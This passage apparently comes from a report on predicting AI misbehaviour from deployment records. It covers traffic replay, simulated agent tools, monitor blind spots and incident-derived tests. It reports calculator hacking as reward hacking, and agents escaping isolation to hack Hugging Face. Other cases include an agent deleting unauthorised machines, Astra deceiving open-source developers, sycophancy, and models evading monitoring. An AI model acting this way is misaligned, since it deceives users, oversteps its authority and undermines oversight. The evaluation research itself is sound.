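which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Common misbehaviours have a high *q*, so they affect the average much more than rare ones. The simulation's greatest success was on lying about tools. GPT-5.2 had done this 65 times per 100,000 replies, the simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. Its greatest failure was on fabricated facts, which went from 268 to 322 per 100,000 while the simulation predicted 127. The two results almost exactly cancelled out.

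Williams and colleagues found no sign that the simulation had an overall advantage. To test the average, they assumed the two methods were equally good, so that in each category the simulation was as likely to win as to lose by the observed margin. They then worked through every possible combination of wins and losses, and 66% favoured the simulation at least as much as the real results did (p = 0.66).

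The verdict depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts, without which the average would have favoured the simulation. In its GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations leads to false positives in this category, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the category's grader is known to be less precise. These doubts are a reason to treat the comparison with caution, but not to discard the result that went most clearly against the method.

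The simulation did better where rates had moved. It had the lower error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly inevitable, since an assumption of no change will do well in the categories that hardly changed. Before release, moreover, nobody knows which categories those will be. Still, old rates can never warn a developer that something is about to get worse, and the simulation sometimes can. Across all three sets of forecasts, it was right about the direction in 84% of the cases where a rate changed by at least 1.5 times. (OpenAI's challenging prompts did worse on the categories they cover.)

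Some of the forecasts were seriously wrong. GPT-5.2 had produced 12.6 replies per 100,000 that encouraged an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, a category called "emotional reliance". The simulation forecast a rate of 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 32.1. In the earlier change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall by about a third, but it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

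Part of the problem was a consistent bias in the simulation, which mattered most where rates hardly changed. For harassment, for example, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0 per 100,000, but its simulated rate was 37.6. GPT-5.4's real rate was 63.4, and its simulated rate was 36.5. Both simulated rates were far too low, but comparing them correctly suggested little change. For this reason, OpenAI now compares one simulation with another. In its GPT-5.6 report, it forecast the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, by simulating both on GPT-5.5's traffic.

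### Forecasts revised after release

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The two weeks of traffic they were trying to predict had already ended, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

Blinding prevented the team from adjusting its forecasts to fit the outcomes. However, only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4. Those beat the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, with p = 0.64. The April forecasts beat them in 12, with p = 0.20. After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look less accurate than they were. Correcting this brought the April result down to 11 categories,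 with p = 0.66. None of the three versions showed a significant advantage over the old rates.

OpenAI never properly checked its forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5. It published them in April, calling the method experimental and its biases "sometimes significant". By July, OpenAI said, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promises to prioritize such checks in future reports. When Williams and colleagues announced the method on a web forum, they argued that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". A developer that keeps improving its method will find it hard to score its forecasts this way unless it also keeps the old version running until the comparison is finished.

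### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 did arithmetic in its browser tool and passed it off as a search, is easy to overlook. Suppose a user asks what the average rent in Leeds would be after a 7% increase. The model enters 1,150 × 1.07 into the browser tool, gets 1,230.50, and presents this as something it found online. The multiplication is correct, but the user believes the model looked up the rent, when it may have guessed. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, which means exploiting the way training rewards a model instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

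Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a tester would not have found it by reading GPT-5's conversations. But those conversations did contain the kinds of question that led GPT-5.1 to do it. Replay removes GPT-5's answer and lets GPT-5.1 respond with the browser tool available. The behaviour then appears in the new replies, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found it there.

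One such case is limited evidence, particularly because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's comparison of forecasts and outcomes. An audit that can find it may still miss a behaviour a hundred times rarer.

Hindsight is also a problem because the team already knew about calculator hacking when it evaluated the audit. People who know what a search should find can unintentionally favour methods that find it. Calculator hacking also may not have been the only new failure in the period. Williams and colleagues say it was the only significant one they are aware of in ChatGPT traffic, but a failure missed by both the audit and the product's users would not count against the method.

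Once calculator hacking was on the list, OpenAI could forecast its rate, but that forecast had the worst error in the GPT-5.4 study. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A team relying on the forecast would have expected a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

That gap is too large to be due to chance. In a sample of 200,000 replies, the forecast corresponds to three or four cases and the real rate to about 70, so the simulated model was behaving differently from the released one. OpenAI later saw no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation had changed considerably by then, but finding none is reassuring only if the simulation would have reproduced the behaviour.

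### Imperfect simulation or changed prompts

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users send different prompts to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own traffic. The total error then splits into two factors:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)].

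In the left-hand bracket, the model and the source of the prompts are the same, so any difference must come from the environment or from chance. In the right-hand bracket, only the source of the prompts differs.

Because the factors multiply, they can cancel out. If the environment halves the rate of some misbehaviour and the old prompts double it, the forecast will be right, but only because the two errors cancel. A developer who then fixes only the environment will make the forecast worse.

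For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. As a rough estimate, if changed prompts contributed a factor of at most 2.5 to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this. Tools are a harder problem because web search results change from day to day.

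OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. In July, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not. A developer can run this check before releasing a new model, because it requires only the current model and records of its traffic.

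The small error from changed prompts is easier to misread. It comes from comparing prompts from GPT-5.2's users with prompts from GPT-5.4's users, in the same chat product, about two months apart. Both models did similar tasks for largely the same people, so the weights would be expected to change little. By contrast, the shop's refund tool attracted complaints, and that alone more than doubled the rate of misbehaviour.

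A much more capable model may change what people ask for in a similar way. Someone who used to ask a chatbot to correct one function might ask its successor to move a company's whole database overnight, and replaying the old request would not test that. The prefixes also contain the old model's side of each conversation. If the new model would have led the first ten exchanges in a different direction, its users will never reach the point where the simulation begins. The figure of 2.5 times therefore describes one step between two similar models, and the error could be larger after a bigger step.

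Rates also vary when the model stays the same. For the GPT-5-series models before GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Users may not account for all of the variation within a deployment, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time.

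Because of this variation, the choice of records matters. A long period covers more seasons and kinds of use, while the latest weeks are more likely to resemble the weeks ahead. Williams and colleagues chose the long period, but later concluded that recent data might have been better. Forecasts from much older conversations, WildChat's prompts of 2023 and 2024, were less accurate but still informative.

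### Agents and simulated tools

Agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent repairing a failing test might read dozens of files, run the test, install a package and query a remote service. A single run can include hundreds of these tool calls. To repeat a recorded run exactly, the developer would need to restore every file and service to its state at the time, which is often impractical.

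A new model with access to live systems might leak confidential data or delete something important, and the test would then cause the harm that the developer was trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead have a second language model simulate the tools. When the new model issues a command, this tool simulator returns a plausible response, and the model carries on as if the command had gone through.

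A simulator with no other information would have to invent the contents of files it had never seen. The researchers therefore gave it four kinds of help:

- It can see the original run. If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary failure. Such failures matter because unexpected tool errors often lead to misaligned behaviour.
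- It has a copy of the code as it stood when the run took place, in an isolated container. It can execute commands there and report what actually happens.
- It can search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- It can read from network services but cannot change anything on them.

Seeing the original run helps less the further the new agent departs from the old one's path. A more capable agent will probably depart from it more often, so seeing the original run may help least with the models that most need testing.

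Williams and colleagues tried the approach on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. The original agent was GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 replaced it for the final turn. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the beginning of each run and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. Without the extra help, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this realism win rate rose to 49.5%, almost the ideal 50%.

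This is a large improvement, but an average can hide rare faults. A simulator that was perfect in 99 runs out of 100 and obviously fake in the other would also score 0.99 × 50% = 49.5%. Severe misbehaviour is rarer than that. In its GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI found actions in its second-highest severity category in one in 10,000 simulated runs for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The simulator could perform badly in exactly the situations that lead to such actions without visibly changing the win rate.

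The result also depends on the judge. Over eight rounds, the researchers improved the instructions for both the judge and the simulator so that the simulator would not win too easily, but both were still based on GPT-5.4 and might overlook the same faults. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the judge, the simulated runs won 42% of the time. The new agent, the new judge or both could explain the drop.

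A more direct test is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 redo the final turns of its own coding runs, and the simulated rates of misalignment were just about within the error bars of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when Sol was used internally. In one real run, a user had authorised Sol to delete three remote machines. Sol could not find them, so it substituted three others without asking, and unsaved work on one of them may have been lost.

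The bank Nubank also uses made-up tool responses in its simulated tests, which have caught simpler faults. *Screen Before You Serve* reports that batches of 100 runs took less than ten minutes and revealed failed tool calls and a version of the system that lacked the component for interpreting them. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems and keeping it consistent with them as they changed. An outdated simulation can accept commands that the real systems no longer do, allowing a broken agent to pass the tests.

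Even a realistic run is useful only if someone notices what went wrong in it. OpenAI tested the model that monitors its coding agents on 21 real runs that people had labelled as severe. The monitor examined each run ten times and recognised the severity in 97.6% of attempts. To imitate an unknown kind of failure, the researchers removed each category in turn from the monitor's instructions, or cut nearly all the detail about it. The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases as at least moderate, but rated fewer than half as severe. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated severe, so most of these failures might never have reached a person. OpenAI says it is adding further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

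The monitor also relies on the agent's written reasoning, which may become less revealing as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the reduction could come from the monitor missing more. However, OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests where it told the model to try, and Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's other alignment tests.

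## Turning incidents into test cases

Replay starts from conversations drawn at random, nearly all of them uneventful. A developer can also start from something that went wrong and build a test around it by finding the cause, reproducing the failure, varying its features, and withholding some variants from the people who train the model.

### Working through one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent looks for a weakness in a program and uses it to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, some got online, exchanged messages on an improvised board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the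 road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI reviewed the records of the agents' runs to find out why they had looked for answers elsewhere. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In a separate technical report, OpenAI adds that training had rewarded some runs in which models cheated or tampered with their surroundings, and that the tests ran without the safeguards its customers get. Without these findings, a tester might treat the incident as a network security problem.

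Records can suggest causes like these, but separating them takes an experiment. For example, an agent that cannot solve its task will tend to keep working, so it is hard to tell from the records whether the impossible task or the extra time did more to produce the misbehaviour.

Repeating the incident exactly would have meant attacking Hugging Face's real systems, so OpenAI built a safer equivalent, which it describes in its report on GPT-6 Astra. The company took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in the infrastructure around the test, where an agent could reach it only by attacking something outside its assignment. Getting this flag took about as much work as an easier ExploitGym task, so no agent could stumble on it. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the real break-in, mounted a substantial attack on this "honeypot"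 in 55.4% of runs. A tester should hope for a high figure from the old model at this stage, because if that model behaves well, the test has probably not reproduced the incident.

The next step is to change one feature at a time. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that attacks on out-of-scope systems could become more than 100 times rarer when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of a normal product, which suggests the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. To isolate the influence of other agents, OpenAI gave models a browsing task and a simulated message board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%.

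A good set of variants also includes harmless ones, in which the model should carry on. Otherwise a model that gives up at the first difficulty will get a perfect score. In the honeypot test, Astra never attacked the second flag and solved 1.3% of its assigned tasks legitimately, which is some sign that it had not stopped trying.

Finally, the developer should keep some variants out of training, because a model that has practised on a test may have learned only that test. OpenAI says it built no training environments to target the honeypot test, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. After Astra's training had finished, it wrote two more tests of whether models respect restrictions. Keeping tests out of training prevents the model from memorising them, but the developers still know about the incident and will train against similar behaviour, since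 it would be negligent not to. Even an unseen variant therefore cannot show how the model would have handled the original incident if the developers had not anticipated it.

### The event and its cause

A developer can test whether the exact event would happen again, or whether its cause is still present. OpenAI does both for factual errors. It keeps conversations in which users flagged a mistake, has a new model write the reply, and counts how often the reply repeats that mistake and how often it contains any mistake. For example, if a user complained that the chatbot gave the wrong year for a treaty, a new model that got the year right but invented a signatory would pass the first test but fail the second.

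Exact tests take little effort, their results are easy to read, and they don't require knowing why the failure happened. If the shop's agent once refunded £4,000 on a £40 order, the shop should check that order before every update. But the agent may now handle that order correctly and still misread the next invoice that uses a comma as a decimal point.

A test of an incident's cause can cover incidents that have not happened yet, but only if the diagnosis is right. If the shop attributes the failure to the comma when the cause was an order containing two currencies, it can write a hundred variants with commas and still miss the problem.

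Astra's results differed widely between the two kinds of test. Astra made no attacks in the honeypot test, which closely resembles the incident. In one of the tests written after its training, a model doing office work runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI does not present this test as a recreation of the Hugging Face incident, and most of the situations are low-stakes. But persisting past a barrier was part of what went wrong in July. A reader who saw only the honeypot result would think the problem had gone away.

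### Failures that nobody reports

In the sum used earlier, *w*ₛ*p*ₛ is how often failures occur in situation *s*. If *r*ₛ is the chance that someone notices such a failure and reports it, then incident records contain failures in proportion to

*w*ₛ*p*ₛ*r*ₛ.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 subtly wrong pieces of medical advice a month and insults 100 users. If people report 1% of the bad advice and half of the insults, the incident file will contain 10 medical errors and 50 insults. Tests built from it will give insults five times the weight of medical errors, although medical errors are ten times as common. Collecting reports for longer will not correct this imbalance. The developer could correct the weights if it knew *r*ₛ, the share of each type of failure that gets reported, but to learn that it would have to count the failures nobody reported.

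OpenAI's collection of user-flagged errors may underrepresent false answers that users believe, since they have no reason to flag them. Users had trouble noticing calculator hacking for much the same reason.

Public collections also favour newsworthy events, as Mengesha and colleagues warned. The AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and near harms, is the obvious place for an outside tester to look for material. In September 2026, the five latest incidents on its front page came from four news stories and a district attorney's press release. Two were about police officers who had used a licence-plate tracking system to follow women they were involved with. The third was about a man who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack, and the fourth was about a man accused of making fake sexual images of a former neighbour. In all four, the harm began with a person's deliberate act.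 Only the fifth involved a system going wrong unprompted, when an AI note-taker added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. One of the police cases dated from 2022 but was added to the database almost four years later.

The note-taker case is a good idea for a test, but a tester would first have to work out what caused the error. The system may have misheard a word, which calls for tests with noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents, or it may have invented the claim during a silence, which calls for recordings with long pauses. To find out which happened, the tester would need the audio, the transcript and the software version, which a news story rarely includes.

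Counting the entries in an incident database is even riskier. An OECD monitor draws its entries from the press, and one of them, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of an article about a product launch. The launch may well belong in a list of hazards, but an evaluator who uses the number of entries to measure how often AI causes harm will partly be measuring how much journalists write about AI. These databases are more useful as a source of scenarios that a tester would not have thought of.

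### Tests built from an older model's mistakes

Even a complete record of failures would cover only the model that produced them. Suppose an old model and a new one each misbehave on 1% of prompts, but on unrelated ones. The developer collects 1,000 prompts on which the old model misbehaved and tries them on the new model, which misbehaves on about ten. The new model has passed 99% of a test that the old one failed completely, yet users will see no improvement. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect will usually be smaller, but it always favours the new model.

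The old model would probably do better on a second attempt too. If a prompt draws a bad reply one time in ten, and the developer made it a test case after seeing one such reply, the same model will still give an acceptable reply nine times in ten. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A developer can allow for it by running the old model again on the finished test instead of counting its original failures.

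OpenAI discloses this kind of selection and warns that error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. It gives a similar warning about a fixed set of jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do worse than Astra on that set, which is expected because the attacks were written to defeat earlier models.

The bias then grows as developers train against the failures they know about. After a few rounds, every new model scores close to 100%, and the test no longer distinguishes a good model from a slightly worse one. OpenAI introduced the challenging prompts because its earlier "Standard" tests had reached this point. It has since retired two tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) for the same reason. Astra scores 99.99% on another test, which measures how well a model resists users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

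A saturated test is still useful because each round of training has presumably fixed some real faults, and the score will fall if one of them returns. But the developer cannot treat a steady 100% as evidence that the model has no new faults.

### Challenging prompts compared with replay

The best direct evidence on how well old failures track real use comes from Williams and colleagues. OpenAI has challenging prompts for nine of their 20 categories, all of them concerned with harmful content. For each of the three steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, they checked whether the new model did better or worse than the old one on the challenging prompts, and whether the real rate of misbehaviour moved the same way. They did the same for replay. That makes 27 comparisons, of which each method got the following number right (the second and fourth rows follow from their category results):

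| | Challenging prompts | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Real rate changed by less | 9 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| All changes | 16 of 27 | 20 of 27 |
| All changes except extremism | 16 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

Replay was right about every large change that the challenging prompts got right, and about five more. Three of those five were in the extremism category, which covers praise, propaganda, recruitment and other help for extremist causes. None of the four models gave an unsafe reply to any of the challenging prompts in that category. But the real rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2, then rose almost sixfold to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The challenging prompts presumably came from failures of models older than GPT-5, and OpenAI had already dealt with those failures.

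Replay correctly forecast an increase, but only from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, well short of 4.6. In simulations of roughly 200,000 replies, rates of 0.8 and 1.3 correspond to about one case and two cases, so replay may have got the direction right partly by luck.

Without extremism, replay's overall lead shrinks to one case. It still leads on large changes, with nine of ten right compared with seven, but ten cases is a small sample. Challenging prompts failed in a different way on violent wrongdoing, predicting a rise at two steps where the real rate fell by more than a third.

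Williams and colleagues also tried to turn scores on the challenging prompts into forecasts of real rates. If *x* is the share of challenging prompts that draw an unsafe reply and *q* is the real rate, they assumed that

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*,

fitted *α* and *β* for each category from the three earlier models, and put in GPT-5.4's score. (They added a small correction to zero scores, since zero has no logarithm.) Three points are very few for fitting a line. Replay came closer to the real rate in six of nine categories, and its average score was better, with p = 0.047.

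They warn against treating that final result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in their estimates from the challenging prompts after seeing the real rates, so the analysis was no longer blind. However, the correction helped the rival method. Before it, replay had won in eight categories (p = 0.006). In the forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release, replay had won in seven (p = 0.13).

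The category scores show that about three-fifths of the advantage came from extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, the two categories in which GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts. The fitted lines turned those perfect scores into forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rates were 4.6 and 11.4. Much of the comparison therefore measured the error from relying on tests that the model already passed perfectly.

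People who build such tests can reply that they never meant them as forecasts. Williams and colleagues themselves call traditional tests crucial for putting models under stress and for catching rare, severe failures. If a prompt once got a model to give usable instructions for a bomb, a developer should try it before every release, whether or not anyone sends it again.

This is a good reason to keep the prompts, but it does not justify every use of them. OpenAI publishes the scores of successive models side by side to compare their performance, and readers will naturally take a better score to mean that the new model is safer in use. In this study, that inference was right in 7 of the 13 cases where safety changed substantially, about as often as chance. The extremism prompts are also a weak stress test if four models in a row have passed all of them. Passing them can confirm that old failures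 have not returned, but it does not show how close the model is to a new one.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A developer that kept perfect records might still wonder whether they would have helped with the next failure. Two well-documented episodes give some idea.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI's checks missed the problem.

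None of the tests OpenAI required before releasing the update measured sycophancy, and the company's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the release process. Most results from the checks it did run were good. It had tested the update on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts had also spent time talking to the model, and a small number of ordinary users had tried it.

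Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

Those users' reactions were operational data, and they misled OpenAI twice. First, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Then OpenAI judged the finished model partly by the same kind of approval. Flattered users are poor judges of whether a model is flattering them, so a larger trial would only have strengthened the case for release. Records of the conversations could have exposed the problem, but only if someone had graded the replies for sycophancy.

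OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A test set drawn from the previous year's conversations would also have given too little weight to the situations where flattery does the most harm.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and to the model's system prompt. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good. For Astra, it also reports tests in which a simulated user discusses mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance over a long conversation and responds to the model's replies. These tests grade every reply, not just the last, so they can catch problems that develop gradually. But the wider problem persists, since emotional reliance rose with GPT-5.4.

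### Agents that reached real systems

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had tested the isolated environment its agents worked in. It was also running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can attack a given target, but OpenAI had no test for whether a model would leave other targets alone.

The records contained several warnings. OpenAI reports that on 8 May, an agent whose task depended on files it could not reach tried and failed to get online. On 12 May, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents crashed an internal service by overloading it. Rebuilding the service happened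 to wipe the board, but the leaders handling the outage had not understood what the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the main break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

By the end of May, someone compiling incidents could have written a test that combined an impossible task, a search for outside help, and agents passing messages to one another. Those are the main elements of the tests that OpenAI wrote after the break-in. Nobody can know whether a test written in June would have changed anything.

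Part of the problem was that no automated monitor was checking the records of these tests, although OpenAI had monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the claim is about the incident OpenAI has studied most closely, and the company says it used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

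Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out an independent analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The signs from May and June fall outside that week, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings.

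Besides adding the new tests, OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as Sol. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is training models to stop and ask when a task is broken, and it plans audits for kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests do not cover. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra*, and restarted one large run on 28 August under stricter requirements. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

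Anthropic, another AI developer, found its cases by reviewing old records. A commentary in SC Media, a computer security trade publication, reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. It found three cases in which models working in test environments supplied by an outside company had reached real systems. In one, a model published malicious software to complete an exercise, and real machines ran it. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so without the review these failures might never have entered any incident record. The failures were also rare enough that, if each case was a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including one.

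OpenAI disclosed a similar case from a test run by the evaluation company Irregular. The exercise gave its target a made-up name that happened to match a real web address. The model was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and it attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario.

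Given that finding, a tester who wrote a separate test for each disclosure would count the same fault several times. Because the fault lay in the environment, the most useful new test is to check the environment's isolation before each run. The exercises had measured the models' hacking skills on the assumption that the environment was isolated. Irregular says it has fixed the fault and told those affected, and it has described further work to document and recheck its environments.

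SC Media warns against lumping these cases together with the Hugging Face incident, and the agents' reasoning supports the distinction. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised, but carried on. No network check would have revealed their willingness to do so, so the model itself needed testing.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test from recent cases in which models attacked real open-source projects. It puts a model in a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts have failed and someone appears to have left internet access on by accident. Everything outside the exercise is simulated. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project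 and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it took malicious actions against outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra had a perfect record on the honeypot test its developer built after the summer's events, but misbehaved in 12% of runs on AISI's test, which was inspired by similar events. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had already objected to the way Astra's rates of specific misbehaviours fell from high to nearly zero. The AI publication Transformer quotes him as saying that this looks like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI fixing particular symptoms and leaving the underlying tendency alone. AISI's result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two tests differ in several ways, including how clearly the outside target lay beyond the assignment.

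Astra also often wrote in its reasoning that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the 12% is much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond their instructions. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much Astra's belief that it was in a simulation affected its behavior.

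## Testing against known attacks and against attackers who adapt

Before criminals attack it, a bank can study attacks on other banks, hire people to imitate them, and see whether its staff notice. Security professionals call this threat-led testing. The information behind it, called threat intelligence, covers who the likely attackers are, what they want and how they work. Threat-led testing resembles building tests from incidents, except that attackers can change their methods once a defence stops them.

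### Rehearsing an attack on a bank

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives European banks a standard procedure for such tests. An outside intelligence firm first works out who might attack the bank and how, and looks for what those attackers could learn about it, such as leaked passwords or software with known flaws. The firm then proposes scenarios, and the bank selects at least three. Together, these must cover an attack that stops a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information.

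Red-teamers then spend at least twelve weeks trying to carry out the scenarios on the bank's live systems. Only a small group at the bank knows about the test. The staff who defend the systems don't, so the exercise shows whether they can detect and respond to an attack, as well as whether the systems can keep attackers out.

Real attackers may take months to prepare, and they can break laws that testers must obey. So if the testers get stuck, the bank may give them a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network, and record that it did so. Otherwise, a bank whose outer defence stopped the testers would learn nothing about the systems behind it.

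The shop from earlier sections illustrates why testing detection and response is valuable. Suppose fraudsters have found a message that makes the agent issue a £40 refund, and they collect 50 refunds an hour. The shop loses £4,000 if staff notice after two hours and £96,000 if they notice after two days. A test that only measured how often the message works on the agent would give the same score in both cases.

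Under DORA, the EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, significant banks must run threat-led tests at least every three years (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025). According to an ECB guide (2025), only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU. AI systems can change a lot in three years, so a bank that tested a chatbot in 2023 might have replaced it with an agent that can move money before testing again in 2026.

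TIBER-EU tests are based mostly on attacks that have already happened. Under the framework, intelligence firms should focus on "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible", and at most one of the three selected scenarios may depart from known threats. This scenario, called scenario-X, can use methods that the firm expects but nobody has seen yet. If the bank did not plan one, the testers can turn an existing scenario into a scenario-X during the test if the bank and the supervising authority agree.

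A scenario based on a known attacker specifies who the attacker is and what they want, but the red-teamers choose their moves as they go, sometimes using new intelligence. A test can therefore be based on observed attacks and still be adaptive. Many AI tests instead replay a list of old prompts word for word.

### Which catalogued attacks have really happened

Testers who cannot afford to hire an intelligence firm can start from public catalogues. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, which covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS, which covers attacks on systems that use AI. Both sort attackers' methods, called techniques, by purpose, such as getting into a system or stealing data.

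MITRE compiles ATT&CK from reports of real intrusions and links its techniques to the groups, software and campaigns involved. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the catalogue contained 178 groups, 949 pieces of software and 59 campaigns in April 2026. By October, MITRE had raised those figures to 182, 971 and 61. The October release also added techniques that involve AI and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The attackers in that breach used AI, which is different from attacking an AI system.

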